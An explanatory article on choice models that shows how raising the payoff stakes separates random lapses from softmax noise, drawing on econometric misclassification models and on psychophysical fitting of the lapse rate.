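# Telling random lapses from softmax choice noise by varying the stakes

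## Random lapses, softmax choice and the rule that combines them

A choice model gives the probability that an agent takes each available option. Any such model of people, animals or learning programs has to allow for mistakes, because an agent that clearly prefers one option will sometimes take another. Researchers in psychology, economics and machine learning often use two simple accounts of these mistakes. In one, the agent occasionally chooses at random, regardless of the payoffs. In the other, the agent always responds to the payoffs, but noisily, and it makes mistakes more often when a mistake reduces its payoff only slightly.

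Suppose an agent chooses many times between a button that pays 3 points and one that pays 2. It knows both payoffs but presses the 2-point button in 29% of trials. Random lapses, softmax choice or a mixture of the two can produce that figure.

The *value* of an option is what it is worth to the agent, here its points. The *payoff difference*, ΔV, is how much more the better option is worth than the worse one. For the two buttons, ΔV is 1 point. An experimenter can multiply every payoff by a *stake multiplier*, k, which changes the payoff difference to kΔV. With k = 5, the buttons are worth 15 and 10 points and differ by 5. The baseline stake is k = 1.

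### Softmax choice

Under *softmax choice* the agent takes each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant, β:

softmax(a) = exp(βV(a)) / (sum of exp(βV(b)) over all options b)

The constant β, called the *inverse temperature*, sets how strongly choice follows value. Reverdy and Leonard (2015), in *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions*, write the rule with a temperature τ, equal to 1/β. The agent always takes the best option in the limit as τ approaches zero (very large β), and all options become equally likely as τ grows without bound (β approaches 0).

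With two options the formula simplifies. Dividing top and bottom by the exponential of the worse option's value leaves only the payoff difference:

P(error) = 1/(1 + exp(βΔV))

An agent with β = 0.9 per point therefore presses the wrong button with probability 1/(1 + 2.46), or 29%. It would do the same if the buttons were worth 103 and 102 points, because only the difference in value matters. Recording the payoffs in tenths of a point would make every value ten times larger and β ten times smaller, without changing the agent's behaviour. The choice probability depends only on the product βΔV, so a figure for β means little without the units of value.

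The word "temperature" refers to different quantities in the literature. The neuroimaging paper *Anterior insular cortex glutamate-glutamine levels predict general psychopathology via heightened error sensitivity* uses a "decision temperature" that is really an inverse temperature, because it multiplies the values and smaller settings make choice more random. A language model's sampling temperature is a separate quantity that controls randomness in the choice of the next token and is not directly tied to how the model's decisions respond to payoffs.

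### Lapses and epsilon-greedy choice

A *lapse* is a choice that the agent makes without regard to the payoffs. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, give an example from vision research in which an observer blinks, misses the stimulus and has to guess. The *lapse probability*, ε, is the share of choices that are lapses. Unless stated otherwise, a lapsing agent picks uniformly at random, so with two options half of its lapses land on the better one and look like correct choices. An agent that always pressed the 3-point button except when it lapsed would have to lapse in 58% of trials to be wrong in 29%.

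*Epsilon-greedy* choice follows the same pattern deliberately. A program playing slot machines might pull the machine with the best record on 90% of its turns and a machine drawn at random on the other 10%, to keep learning about the rest. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) show in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* that the equations for inattention, slips of movement and epsilon-greedy exploration all lead to the same choice curve. "Lapse" in this sense describes how choices relate to payoffs, whatever the cause.

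### The combined rule

An agent may do both. With probability ε it lapses, and half of those choices are errors. With probability 1 − ε it follows the softmax rule. Adding the two routes to an error gives

P(error) = ε/2 + (1 − ε)/(1 + exp(βkΔV))

With ε = 0.1, β = 1 per point and the baseline stake, the lapse term is 0.05 and the softmax term is 0.9 × 0.269 = 0.242, so the error rate is 29.2%. In a thousand trials, this agent lapses about 100 times and makes about 292 errors, 50 from lapses and 242 from softmax noise. The other 50 lapses don't show up as errors because the agent happens to press the correct button.

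The rule reduces to pure softmax choice when ε = 0 and to epsilon-greedy choice as β goes to infinity. In the epsilon-greedy limit, the softmax term vanishes and the error rate is ε/2, as long as one option is better. If β = 0, or if the two options are worth the same, the agent picks each with probability one half whatever ε is, so such trials carry no information about lapses.

*Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology* uses the same two-option rule, with ω in place of β, and includes the lapse term to allow for unintended choices due to inattention or motor error. Adding this term made the model's predictive score slightly worse, by 31 with a standard error of 43, so the researchers left it out. Participants may rarely have lapsed, or the inverse temperature, which the researchers had already divided into seven components, may have absorbed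 the lapses that did occur. The lapse parameter and the inverse temperature can account for the same errors, and choices at a single payoff difference can't distinguish them. Raising the stakes helps because k enters only the softmax term.

For n options the rule gives the probability of each option a:

P(a) = ε/n + (1 − ε)·softmax(a)

Bouchacourt, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Fast rule switching and slow rule updating in a perceptual categorization task*, used this form to model the choices of two macaques that sorted coloured shapes by moving their eyes to one of four positions. With four possible responses, the lapse term is ε/4. They set β at 10, high enough that the softmax nearly always selects the best option, and attributed the graded errors to noise in the monkeys' perception of the stimulus. A separate softmax noise parameter could not have been estimated separately from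 that perceptual noise.

### Three ways of counting random errors

The *error floor* is the error rate that remains however large the payoff difference becomes. If an agent lapses with probability ε and then picks uniformly between two options, the floor is half the lapse rate, ε/2. Most confusion over lapses comes from missing this factor of two.

A modeller can instead suppose that the agent settles on an option and that its response then comes out reversed with probability e, as when a finger hits the wrong key. Write s for the softmax error probability. An error now arises when a correct decision flips or when a wrong decision stays as it is:

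P(error) = e(1 − s) + (1 − e)s = e + (1 − 2e)s

If wrong key presses occur with probability e, the choice probability is e + (1 − 2e)s, which has a floor of e. This equals ε/2 + (1 − ε)s for every value of s when ε = 2e. In a two-option task, a 10% chance of choosing at random therefore gives the same choice probabilities as a 5% chance of pressing the wrong key, at any stake.

Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, uses a third symbol, λ. It appears in the *psychometric function*, the curve that relates the probability of a response to the strength of a stimulus. Wichmann and Hill place the upper end of this curve at 1 − λ, where the *lapse rate* λ reflects how often observers respond incorrectly regardless of stimulus intensity. The lapse rate is a floor on the error rate, and it equals ε/2 when lapsing observers choose uniformly between two responses.

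| Symbol | What it counts | Floor, two options | Floor, n options | Value when ε = 10%, two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | choices made at random | ε/2 | ε(n − 1)/n | 10% |
| e | responses that differ from the option the agent settled on | e | e | 5% |
| λ | errors at the upper end of the psychometric function | λ | λ | 5% |

With more options, a random choice is less likely to be right, so the floor is closer to ε. *ASTEROID*, a paper on a clinical test of stereo vision with four alternatives, sets λ at 0.03. If lapses are uniform guesses, that floor implies ε = 0.04, compared with 0.06 in a two-option task.

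"Lapse rate" has no settled meaning even within psychophysics. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* uses the term for the share of trials on which the subject guesses, which is ε. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, define it as the share of trials on which a participant fails to respond or responds randomly, and they model a lapse as a response with an even chance of being correct. On that definition, a lapse rate of 5% lowers the top of the curve to 97.5%. Yet they give 19% as a realistic lapse rate for children, a figure from an earlier study in which children got 19% of easy "catch" trials wrong. That error rate is only a lower bound on the lapse rate as they define it, because some guesses are correct. If those trials offered two responses and all the errors came from guessing, the children guessed on 38% of them.

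The same kind of slip can occur with four responses. Bouchacourt and colleagues set ε to 0.02 because their monkeys moved their eyes along the wrong one of two response axes in 2% of trials once performance had levelled off. But each axis has two of the four positions, so under their own formula only half of all lapses would fall on the wrong axis. If those errors were all lapses, ε should have been about 0.04. The discrepancy hardly matters in a study of rule learning, but it would matter a good deal in one meant to measure ε.

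In tasks with a left and a right response, the psychometric function has an error floor at each end, γ and λ. Pisupati and colleagues show that under random guessing γ and λ add up to ε, and the agent's guessing bias determines how much of ε goes to each. An agent that always guesses "left" when it lapses makes no lapse errors on left trials and errs on every lapse on right trials. Each floor equals ε/2 only if guessing is unbiased.

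### Where the parts come from

Psychophysicists introduced the lapse rate λ mainly to keep lapses from biasing their estimates of the curve's threshold and slope, which are the quantities that interest them. Wichmann and Hill regard the value of λ itself as secondary.

Economists encountered this problem in experiments on risky choice, where the same person often answers the same question differently on two occasions. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, start from two 1994 papers that compared theories of decision under risk using different assumptions about error. Harless and Camerer assumed an error rate that did not depend on the problem. Hey and Orme added random noise to the subject's valuation, an approach economists name after the nineteenth-century psychophysicist Gustav Fechner. Under Fechner noise, a subject errs only when the noise outweighs the payoff difference,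 so larger differences mean fewer errors. If the noise in the difference follows a logistic distribution, the result is exactly the two-option softmax formula.

Economists call a lapse a *tremble*. Moffatt and Peters (2001), in *Testing for the Presence of a Tremble in Economic Experiments*, define it as a decision made completely at random, without regard to the explanatory variables. A tremble can be combined with another source of variation, as the lapse is in the combined rule. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, compared several such combinations on two samples of 46 people who each faced 90 pairwise choices. The best-fitting model combined a tremble with random preferences, meaning that a person's tastes vary from one choice to the next, rather than with Fechner noise. This is evidence for a payoff-independent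 component in human choice, but weaker evidence for the softmax half of the rule.

The names epsilon-greedy and softmax come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from reward. In that field, both are ways to make a program try options that do not currently look best. The softmax formula is older than that use and has several names. Reverdy and Leonard point out that econometricians call it the conditional logit.

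### What an error reveals about values

The kind of error an agent makes matters because an observer can learn different things from each. In a softmax agent, the error rate measures the payoff difference, because βΔV equals the logarithm of the odds of a correct choice. An error rate of 29% gives βΔV = 0.90. If the same agent errs in 12% of choices between two other options, βΔV is 1.99 for that pair, and an observer can infer that the second pair differs in value by about 2.2 times as much as the first. This inference is possible only because the agent makes mistakes, since a flawless agent would reveal only the order of its preferences.

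A lapse carries no such information, because during a lapse the agent would choose with the same probabilities if the payoffs were equal or reversed. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.58 errs in 29% of trials for both pairs, so an observer can learn which option it ranks higher but not by how much.

Mistaking lapses for softmax errors therefore distorts estimates of value, and the distortion is worst when the stakes are highest. The mixed agent with ε = 0.1 has an error rate that can never fall below 5%. An observer who assumes pure softmax choice infers βΔV = 2.94 from a 5% error rate. That is only about 3.3 times what the observer would infer from the two buttons, even if the true payoff difference is a thousand times as large. Some systems that learn a reward function from human preferences guard against this by assuming in advance that 10% of the answers are random.

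Including a lapse rate in a model can make a subject's decision strategy look better than it was, because real flaws in the strategy may be fitted as lapses. But if the lapse rate is left out, guesses count against the strategy and make it look worse than it was. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* describes this problem and, as a compromise, includes a lapse rate in every model and constrains it with a prior distribution in the Bayesian ones.

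A psychometric function can also level off short of perfect accuracy without any lapses. Its horizontal axis is the strength of the stimulus, and however clear the stimulus is, the agent is still comparing finite rewards. A softmax agent that knows for certain that one response will earn a reward r and the other nothing still errs with probability 1/(1 + exp(βr)). Pisupati and colleagues argue that much of the apparent lapsing in their rats was of this kind, and so reflected the values of the actions.

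## Why larger payoff differences remove softmax errors but not lapses

At a single payoff difference, an experimenter can measure only one error rate, which many pairs of ε and β fit. When two options differ by 1 point, the mixed agent described earlier, with ε = 0.10 and β = 1, chooses the worse one 29.2% of the time. A pure softmax agent with β = 0.886 and an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.584 have the same error rate. More trials at this stake would make the estimate of that rate more precise but would not distinguish the three agents.

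Multiplying the payoffs separates them:

| Agent | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (ε = 0.10, β = 1) | 29.2% | 15.7% | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| Pure softmax (β = 0.886) | 29.2% | 14.5% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.584) | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% |

The epsilon-greedy agent is easy to distinguish from the other two as soon as the stake doubles. The other two agents' error rates still differ by only 1.2 percentage points at k = 2, but by k = 8 the pure softmax agent errs about once in 1,200 choices and the mixed agent once in 20.

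### How fast the softmax errors disappear

For a softmax agent, the odds of an error (the number of errors per correct choice) are exp(−βkΔV), so doubling the stake squares the odds. The pure softmax agent makes 0.41 errors per correct choice at the baseline stake, 0.17 at k = 2, 0.029 at k = 4 and 0.0008 at k = 8. Once errors are rare, the error rate nearly equals the odds, so it also falls roughly as exp(−βkΔV). This approximation is poor at low stakes but improves as the stake rises. It gives 36.8% at βkΔV = 1, where the true error rate is 26.9%, and 1.83% at βkΔV = 4, where the true rate is 1.80%.

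The lapse term does not depend on k, so lapses add 5 percentage points to the mixed agent's error rate at every stake. Softmax noise adds 24.2 points at k = 1, the baseline stake, 10.7 at k = 2, 1.6 at k = 4 and 0.03 at k = 8. Lapses therefore cause about a sixth of the agent's errors at k = 1 and more than 99% at k = 8.

The same pattern appears in β if an analyst assumes pure softmax choice. At each stake, the implied β is the logarithm of the odds of a correct choice, divided by kΔV. For the pure softmax agent, it is 0.886 at every stake. For the mixed agent, it falls from 0.89 to 0.84, 0.66 and 0.37 as the stakes rise, as if the agent became less sensitive to each point when more points were at stake. For the epsilon-greedy agent, it halves with each doubling of the stakes.

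Unlike raising the stakes, lowering them can't reveal lapses in an agent that also has softmax noise. If the experimenter cuts all payoffs to a tenth, the mixed agent and the pure softmax agent both err in 47.8% of choices. The epsilon-greedy agent still errs in 29.2%, so low stakes can identify an agent with no softmax noise.

### Solving for the lapse probability from two stakes

If the combined rule is exactly right, two stakes are enough to recover both unknowns. Write z for βkΔV, so that P(error) = ε/2 + (1 − ε)/(1 + exp(z)). Doubling both sides and subtracting from 1 gives

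1 − 2P(error) = (1 − ε) − 2(1 − ε)/(1 + exp(z)) = (1 − ε)·(exp(z) − 1)/(exp(z) + 1)

The last fraction is the hyperbolic tangent of z/2, a function that rises from 0 when z = 0 towards 1 as z grows. So

1 − 2P(error) = (1 − ε)·tanh(βkΔV/2)

The left-hand side is the share of correct choices minus the share of errors. It is 0 for an agent that chooses at random and 1 for one that never errs. On the right, the lapse probability sets the height of the curve, and β sets how quickly the curve approaches that height as the stake rises.

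Now let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates at stakes 1 and 2, and let x = βΔV/2. The identity gives 1 − 2e₁ = (1 − ε)·tanh x and 1 − 2e₂ = (1 − ε)·tanh 2x. Dividing the second equation by the first removes ε:

R = (1 − 2e₂)/(1 − 2e₁) = tanh 2x / tanh x

A standard identity for the hyperbolic tangent is tanh 2x = 2 tanh x/(1 + tanh² x), so R = 2/(1 + tanh² x). Rearranging gives x, and putting x back into the first equation gives ε:

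tanh² x = 2/R − 1

1 − ε = (1 − 2e₁)/tanh x

To five decimal places, the mixed agent has e₁ = 0.29205 and e₂ = 0.15728. The two differences are then 0.41590 and 0.68544, and R = 1.6481. So tanh² x = 0.2135, tanh x = 0.4621 and x = 0.500. Since ΔV = 1, β = 2x = 1.00. The lapse probability is ε = 0.10, because 1 − ε = 0.41590/0.4621 = 0.900. The table's rounded percentages give ε = 0.098 and β = 0.998.

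The same formula works for any stake and its double, with x equal to βkΔV/2 at the lower stake. For other multiples there is no formula this simple, but a computer can find x numerically. The ratio of the two hyperbolic tangents falls steadily as x rises, so at most one value of x fits.

When e₁ is 29.2%, the conclusion depends entirely on how far errors fall at the second stake:

| Error rate at k = 2 | Implied ε | Implied β |
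|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 0 | 0.89 |
| 15.7% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 20.0% | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| 25.0% | 0.49 | 2.28 |
| 29.2% | 0.584 | infinite |

An error rate at k = 2 that is clearly below 14.5% implies a negative lapse probability, and one above 29.2% has no solution. Either result means that the combined rule does not describe the agent, unless sampling error produced it. The calculation is also sensitive to small changes in the error rates. Between the first two rows, a shift of 1.2 percentage points in one error rate moves ε from 0 to 0.10.

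### What the two-stake solution assumes

The calculation requires that doubling the payoffs doubles βkΔV, which holds if the agent's valuation is proportional to the stake and its inverse temperature stays the same. If a softmax agent errs in 29.2% of choices at the baseline stake, and doubling the payoffs multiplies the difference in value it assigns to the options by only 1.7, its error rate at k = 2 is 18.2%. The formula then gives a lapse probability of 25%, even though the agent never lapses. If an agent instead concentrates harder when more is at stake, its β is higher at k = 2, and the formula underestimates its lapse probability.

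The calculation also requires the noise to have the softmax form. Suppose the agent's valuations have normally distributed noise, as in the probit model that economists often use instead of the logistic one. If this agent has the same lapse probability of 0.10 and also errs in 29.2% of choices at the baseline stake, its error rates at the four stakes are 29.2%, 14.8%, 5.6% and 5.0%, close to the mixed agent's. But normal noise produces large mistakes less often than logistic noise, so errors fall a little faster as the stakes rise. Applying the formula to stakes 1 and 2 therefore gives ε = 0.025, a quarter of the true value.

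Testing at more stakes reveals this problem. For the mixed agent in the first table, every pair of adjacent stakes gives ε = 0.10. For the agent with normal noise, stakes 1 and 2 give 0.025, stakes 2 and 4 give 0.08, and stakes 4 and 8 give 0.10. The disagreement between these estimates shows that the softmax form is wrong for this agent. The estimates still approach the correct value as the stakes rise, because noise errors become too rare for their exact distribution to matter.

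### The error floor without the softmax form

Suppose an experimenter assumes only that errors not caused by lapses become rarer as the payoff difference grows and eventually vanish. Lapses can't produce more errors than the experimenter observes, so ε is at most twice the error rate at any stake. For the mixed agent, this upper bound on ε is 58.4% at k = 1, 31.5% at k = 2, 13.2% at k = 4 and 10.1% at k = 8.

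There is no matching lower limit above zero. An agent that never lapses could have noise errors that fall from 29.2% to 5.0% between k = 1 and k = 8 and reach zero only at much higher stakes. Its choices at the four stakes would be the same as the mixed agent's. Without the logistic form or some other assumption about how fast noise errors shrink, the floor is identified only in the limit as payoff differences grow without bound.

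High stakes can show that lapses are rare with almost no assumptions. For example, an agent that errs in 0.08% of choices at k = 8 lapses in at most 0.17% of them. Showing that lapses are common requires an assumption about the noise, though in practice it can be a weak one. If the error rate stayed at 5% at k = 16, 32 and 64, then without lapses, noise errors would have to fall quickly at first, stop falling over an eightfold rise in payoffs, and vanish only later. The choices don't rule this out, but few models of noise behave that way.

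### The same problem in survey data

Econometricians met this problem in survey answers. A respondent may misunderstand a yes-or-no question, or an interviewer may tick the wrong box, so that the data contain a "yes" where the truth is "no". Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, worked out how to estimate a choice model from such data. In their model, the probability of a recorded "yes" is

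P(yes) = α₀ + (1 − α₀ − α₁)·F(z)

Here α₀ is the probability that a true "no" appears as a "yes", and α₁ is the probability that a true "yes" appears as a "no". F(z) is the probability of a true "yes", where z is a weighted sum of the explanatory variables. F rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. In a logit model, F is the logistic function, which is the two-option softmax formula.

This becomes the combined rule if "yes" means that the agent chose the left-hand option and z is β times the difference in value between the options (left minus right). Then α₀ and α₁ are the two error floors of the psychometric function, γ and λ. They add up to ε, so the factor in front of F is 1 − ε, and each equals ε/2 if guessing is unbiased.

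The researchers' condition on the error probabilities is α₀ + α₁ < 1. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls it relatively weak, because it fails only when misclassification is so common that, on average, one can't tell from the record which outcome occurred. For random choice, the condition becomes ε < 1, which holds for any agent that doesn't lapse every time.

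The condition that α₀ + α₁ < 1 matters more when errors reverse the agent's response. An agent that prefers the better option and presses the wrong key 5% of the time has the same choice probabilities, at every stake, as an agent that prefers the worse option equally strongly and presses the wrong key 95% of the time. For the second agent, α₀ + α₁ = 1.9. Because choices can't distinguish the two agents, the condition excludes the second by assumption. Abrevaya and Hausman (1999) point out in *Semiparametric Estimation with Mismeasured Dependent Variables* that when the sum is above 1, an estimator that relies on the condition returns the agent's preferences with the sign reversed.

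Given the condition and the right F, maximum likelihood recovers α₀, α₁ and the weights in z. Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, explain for the probit version that the parameters can be told apart because F is curved. If F were a straight line, misclassification would only make it shallower, as would a weaker response to the explanatory variables. The stakes experiment has this difficulty when payoff differences are small, because tanh(βkΔV/2) is then almost exactly βkΔV/2 and the data identify little beyond the product (1 − ε)β. For example, an agent with ε = 0.10 and β = 1 and an agent with ε = 0 and β = 0.9 both err in about 46% of choices when the payoff difference is 0.2 points, and their error rates differ by only 0.003 percentage points. Separating ε from β requires larger payoff differences, where the curve bends.

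Hausman reports simulations in which ignoring a misclassification rate of only 2% substantially biased the estimates in large samples. The 1998 paper also analysed whether people in the US Current Population Survey had changed jobs. It used a probit model that allowed for misclassification, and estimated that 6% of people who had stayed in their jobs were recorded as job changers and 31% of job changers were recorded as stayers. Respondents would produce these rates if they answered without regard to the truth 37% of the time and said "no change" in 84% of those answers.

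They then repeated the analysis without assuming a shape for F. They first estimated the weights in z from how well the ranking of people by z matched their answers, then fitted a curve that could take any shape as long as it never fell as z rose. The lower end of the curve corresponds to α₀ and the upper end to 1 − α₁. Hausman describes the results as quite similar to the probit ones and concludes that the simpler method may often be good enough. In a draft of the same article, he gives the new estimates as 4% and 40%. The estimate for job changers thus moved by 9 percentage points when the assumption about F changed, which is a large change for someone mainly interested in the error floor, even though the standard errors were small in both analyses.

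Meyer and Mittag checked such estimates against the truth by linking survey answers about food stamps, a US welfare benefit, to administrative records of who had received them. Estimators that assumed a constant misclassification rate were sensitive to the assumed shape of F. When the rate varied with the explanatory variables, these estimators gave more biased results than ignoring misclassification did, in every case they examined. In a stakes experiment the main explanatory variable is kΔV, so the same problem could arise if the lapse probability changes with the stake.

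They also found that estimators were more robust when they used outside information about the error rates, because they no longer had to infer those rates from the shape of F. In a choice experiment, trials with very high stakes can supply this information. Softmax errors should be negligible in those trials, so an experimenter can use them to estimate the error floor, and then use that floor when estimating β from the remaining trials.

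Researchers who don't trust any assumed F can estimate a range of values instead of a single one. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) derives bounds on the true probability of an outcome from limited knowledge about the errors, such as that people who took part in a welfare programme misreport their participation more often than people who did not. The limit of twice the observed error rate is the same kind of bound.

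### What the stakes leave undetermined

Unlike the lapse probability, β has a unit, and no set of stakes can separate β from the unit in which the agent values its payoffs. The two-stake solution recovers only the product βΔV. The calculation for the mixed agent gave β = 1 because it assumed that one point was worth exactly 1 to the agent. Raising k multiplies the product by the same factor however it is split between β and ΔV, so it doesn't help separate them.

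This is a general property of softmax choice. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) divides each option's utility by a noise parameter and restates a theorem that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. According to the theorem, softmax choice probabilities determine the scaled value of every option, here βV, up to a constant added to all of them. They don't determine utility and noise separately. Abrevaya and Hausman note that in binary choice models, the data likewise identify only the ratio of the coefficients to the standard deviation of the noise.

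If βΔV is 2 for one person and 1 for another with the same two prizes, the first may care twice as much about the difference or may choose with half the noise. A comparison within one person can be more informative if the experimenter has reason to think that the person's values stay fixed while the noise changes. In Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' model of choice under time pressure, utility is stable and noise falls as the person has longer to decide, vanishing when time is unlimited. Under these assumptions, if βΔV doubles when the person gets more time, the noise has halved, although its absolute level remains unknown.

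Similar limits apply to *inverse reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two difficulties. First, several reward functions can be consistent with the same behaviour, even when the algorithm has the right model of how the agent chooses. The unknown unit of value is an example. Second, if the model is wrong, the inferred reward may be wrong too. The agent with normal noise whose lapse probability came out at 0.025 is an example of this kind of error. Learning the behavioural model from the same data does not necessarily help. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that an algorithm that learns the reward function and the behavioural model together, with a bias towards jointly simple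 explanations, always admits degenerate solutions. Such a solution can fit the choices perfectly, as in the case of the agent that prefers the worse option and nearly always presses the wrong key.

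## How psychophysics estimates the lapse rate

Psychophysicists who study vision and hearing also have to separate two kinds of error. An observer picking the brighter of two lights makes some mistakes because the lights look alike, and a few more because of blinks and slips of the finger. Making one light much brighter removes the first kind and leaves the second, just as raising the stakes removes softmax errors and leaves lapses. Much of what psychophysicists know about fitting such data therefore applies to a stakes experiment. The main difference is that a stakes experiment is meant to measure lapses, which psychophysicists usually treat as a nuisance.

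### The four-parameter curve

The standard psychometric function gives the probability of a correct response to a stimulus of strength x as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, commonly a logistic, cumulative normal or Weibull function. It has two parameters of its own, a threshold and a slope, which makes four in all:

| Parameter | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
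| Threshold | shifts the curve left or right; F reaches one half at this stimulus strength |
| Slope | sets how steeply the curve rises at the threshold |
| Guess rate, γ | sets the bottom of the curve; 1/2 in a task with two alternatives |
| Lapse rate, λ | lowers the top of the curve from 1 to 1 − λ |

The lapse rate also affects the curve below its top, because the factor in front of F scales the whole rise to fit between γ and 1 − λ. With two alternatives, an observer at threshold is correct 75% of the time if λ = 0 and 72% if λ = 0.06.

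The combined rule, in its tanh form, is a special case of this function:

P(correct) = 1/2 + (1/2 − ε/2)·tanh(βkΔV/2)

Here γ = 1/2, λ = ε/2 and F is the hyperbolic tangent, which reaches one half when kΔV is about 1.1/β. The inverse temperature β therefore sets both the threshold and the slope, which a psychophysicist has to estimate separately. Because it has one fewer unknown, a stakes experiment can estimate λ more precisely from the same number of trials, if the softmax form is right.

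### Errors on easy stimuli

An observer with perfect sight would still get some easy trials wrong. Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005), in *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions*, model each trial with the same kind of mixture as the combined rule, where ε is the probability of a lapse. Treutwein and Strasburger, in *Fitting the psychometric function*, attribute misses on strong stimuli to failures of attention or equipment.

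The size of the floor depends on the kind of lapse. Wichmann and Hill (2001) distinguish an observer who misses the stimulus and guesses from one who misses the response deadline, which the experimenter scores as an error. If lapses occur in 4% of trials, λ is 0.02 for guesses, because half of them are right, and 0.04 for missed deadlines. Wichmann and Hill describe both with λ alone. This is exact for guesses, but missed deadlines would also lower the bottom of the curve from 50% to 48%, which a model with γ fixed at one half does not include. In a stakes experiment, it is simpler to record missed deadlines separately from wrong choices.

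### The cost of one slip

When Wichmann and Hill wrote their paper, experimenters commonly fixed λ at zero, which assumes that observers never lapse. This assumption is most harmful when experimenters fit the curve by *maximum likelihood*, the usual method, which selects the parameter values that make the observed responses most probable. These values also maximize the *log-likelihood*, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of all the responses. A response that is nearly impossible under the model adds a large negative number to this sum.

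When βkΔV = 8, the probability of an error under pure softmax choice is about 1 in 3,000, so a single error lowers the log-likelihood (natural log) by 8.0. With a 5% error floor, the probability is 150 times higher and the same error lowers the log-likelihood by 3.0. As the stake rises further, the reduction grows in proportion to the stake if there is no floor, but never exceeds 3.0 with a 5% floor.

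If λ is fixed at zero, only a lower β can make the error more probable. Halving β reduces the error's negative log-likelihood from 8.0 to 4.0, but it also raises the predicted error rate at every other stake, where the original β may fit the data well. The best-fitting β is a compromise between these two effects. Suppose an agent makes 100 choices at each of the stakes 1, 2, 4 and 8, with ΔV = 1, and errs 27, 12, 2 and 0 times. A softmax model without lapses fits these data best with β = 0.99. If the agent had made one more error, at the highest stake, the estimate would have been 0.91, so one response in 400 changes it by 8%.

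Regular lapses distort the fit much more. The next table shows a pure softmax model fitted to the error rates expected from the mixed agent (ε = 0.10, β = 1), with equal numbers of trials at the four stakes. The fitted β is 0.58.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed agent's error rate | 29.2% | 15.7% | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| Error rate in the pure softmax fit | 35.9% | 23.9% | 9.0% | 1.0% |

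The fitted curve is wrong at every stake. It is too shallow to match the agent's rapid improvement at low stakes, but it still predicts far too few errors at the highest stake.

Wichmann and Hill give a more extreme example from a visual detection task with six blocks of 50 trials. Their imaginary observer makes no errors in the first 49 trials of the last block, and the curve fitted at that point has a slope of 1.045. The observer blinks on the last trial and guesses wrongly. With λ fixed at zero, the slope drops to 0.560. With λ free to vary, the slope is 1.062 and the estimate of λ is 0.014.

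### Wichmann and Hill's simulations

Wichmann and Hill acknowledge that this example might look exaggerated, because the stimulus in the last block was much stronger than the others. To test how much lapses matter in ordinary experiments, they simulated observers in a two-alternative task with true lapse rates from 0 to 0.05. Each simulated experiment used six stimulus strengths, placed according to one of seven *sampling schemes*. Some clustered the stimuli near the threshold, some spread them widely, and others favoured hard or easy stimuli. The observers answered between 20 and 160 times at each strength, or 120 to 960 times in total. For each combination of settings, they generated 2,000 data sets and fitted them either with λ fixed at zero or with λ free to vary between 0 and 0.06.

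When λ was fixed at zero, the bias grew with the true lapse rate. In the worst case, the estimated threshold was off by about 8% of the stimulus range and the estimated slope was 30% too shallow. The four schemes with the most bias all included stimuli easy enough for F to exceed 0.9.

Experimenters can't count on avoiding the bias by leaving out easy stimuli, since the threshold estimates were noticeably biased even in a scheme where observers never scored above 80%. Easy stimuli are also worth including because responses to them carry a lot of information about the curve, and in the simulations they made slope estimates more precise.

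With λ fixed at zero, collecting more data reduced the random error but not the bias, so researchers would have become more confident in a wrong answer. Wichmann and Hill regard a bias as significant if it exceeds a quarter of the estimate's standard deviation. With 960 trials, the bias exceeded that limit in all seven schemes for virtually every nonzero lapse rate, and the true value often lay outside the 95% confidence interval.

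Letting λ vary between 0 and 0.06 halved the largest threshold bias, to about 4% of the stimulus range. With 480 trials or more, both threshold and slope were "essentially unbiased" under every scheme. With 120 trials, slopes came out slightly too steep, and in three of the schemes the bias was still significant at lapse rates of 0.04 and above.

These results are about thresholds and slopes. Wichmann and Hill warn that the fitted λ is a poor estimate of the observer's lapse rate. The estimate depends on very few errors. An observer with λ = 0.02 who sees the strongest stimulus 20 times will make 0.4 errors on it on average, and with 160 presentations the average is still only 3.2. Lapses also cause errors on weaker stimuli, but these can't be distinguished from errors due to poor visibility. The method corrects the threshold and slope, as Wichmann and Hill intended, but an experimenter can't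 rely on it to measure ε.

The ceiling of 0.06 also reflects their purpose, because they think an observer with a higher lapse rate needs to be encouraged or replaced. With two alternatives, it keeps the estimate of ε at or below 0.12, so the children who got 19% of easy trials wrong could not have received an estimate near their true rate. A ceiling this low could determine the result of a stakes experiment before any data are collected.

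### Prins's failed replication

Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, tried to reproduce these results. He too found significant bias when observers lapsed and λ was fixed at zero. But when he let λ vary as Wichmann and Hill suggest, both threshold and slope estimates were still systematically biased. In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins adds that the bias was especially large when an *adaptive method* chose each stimulus based on the observer's earlier responses.

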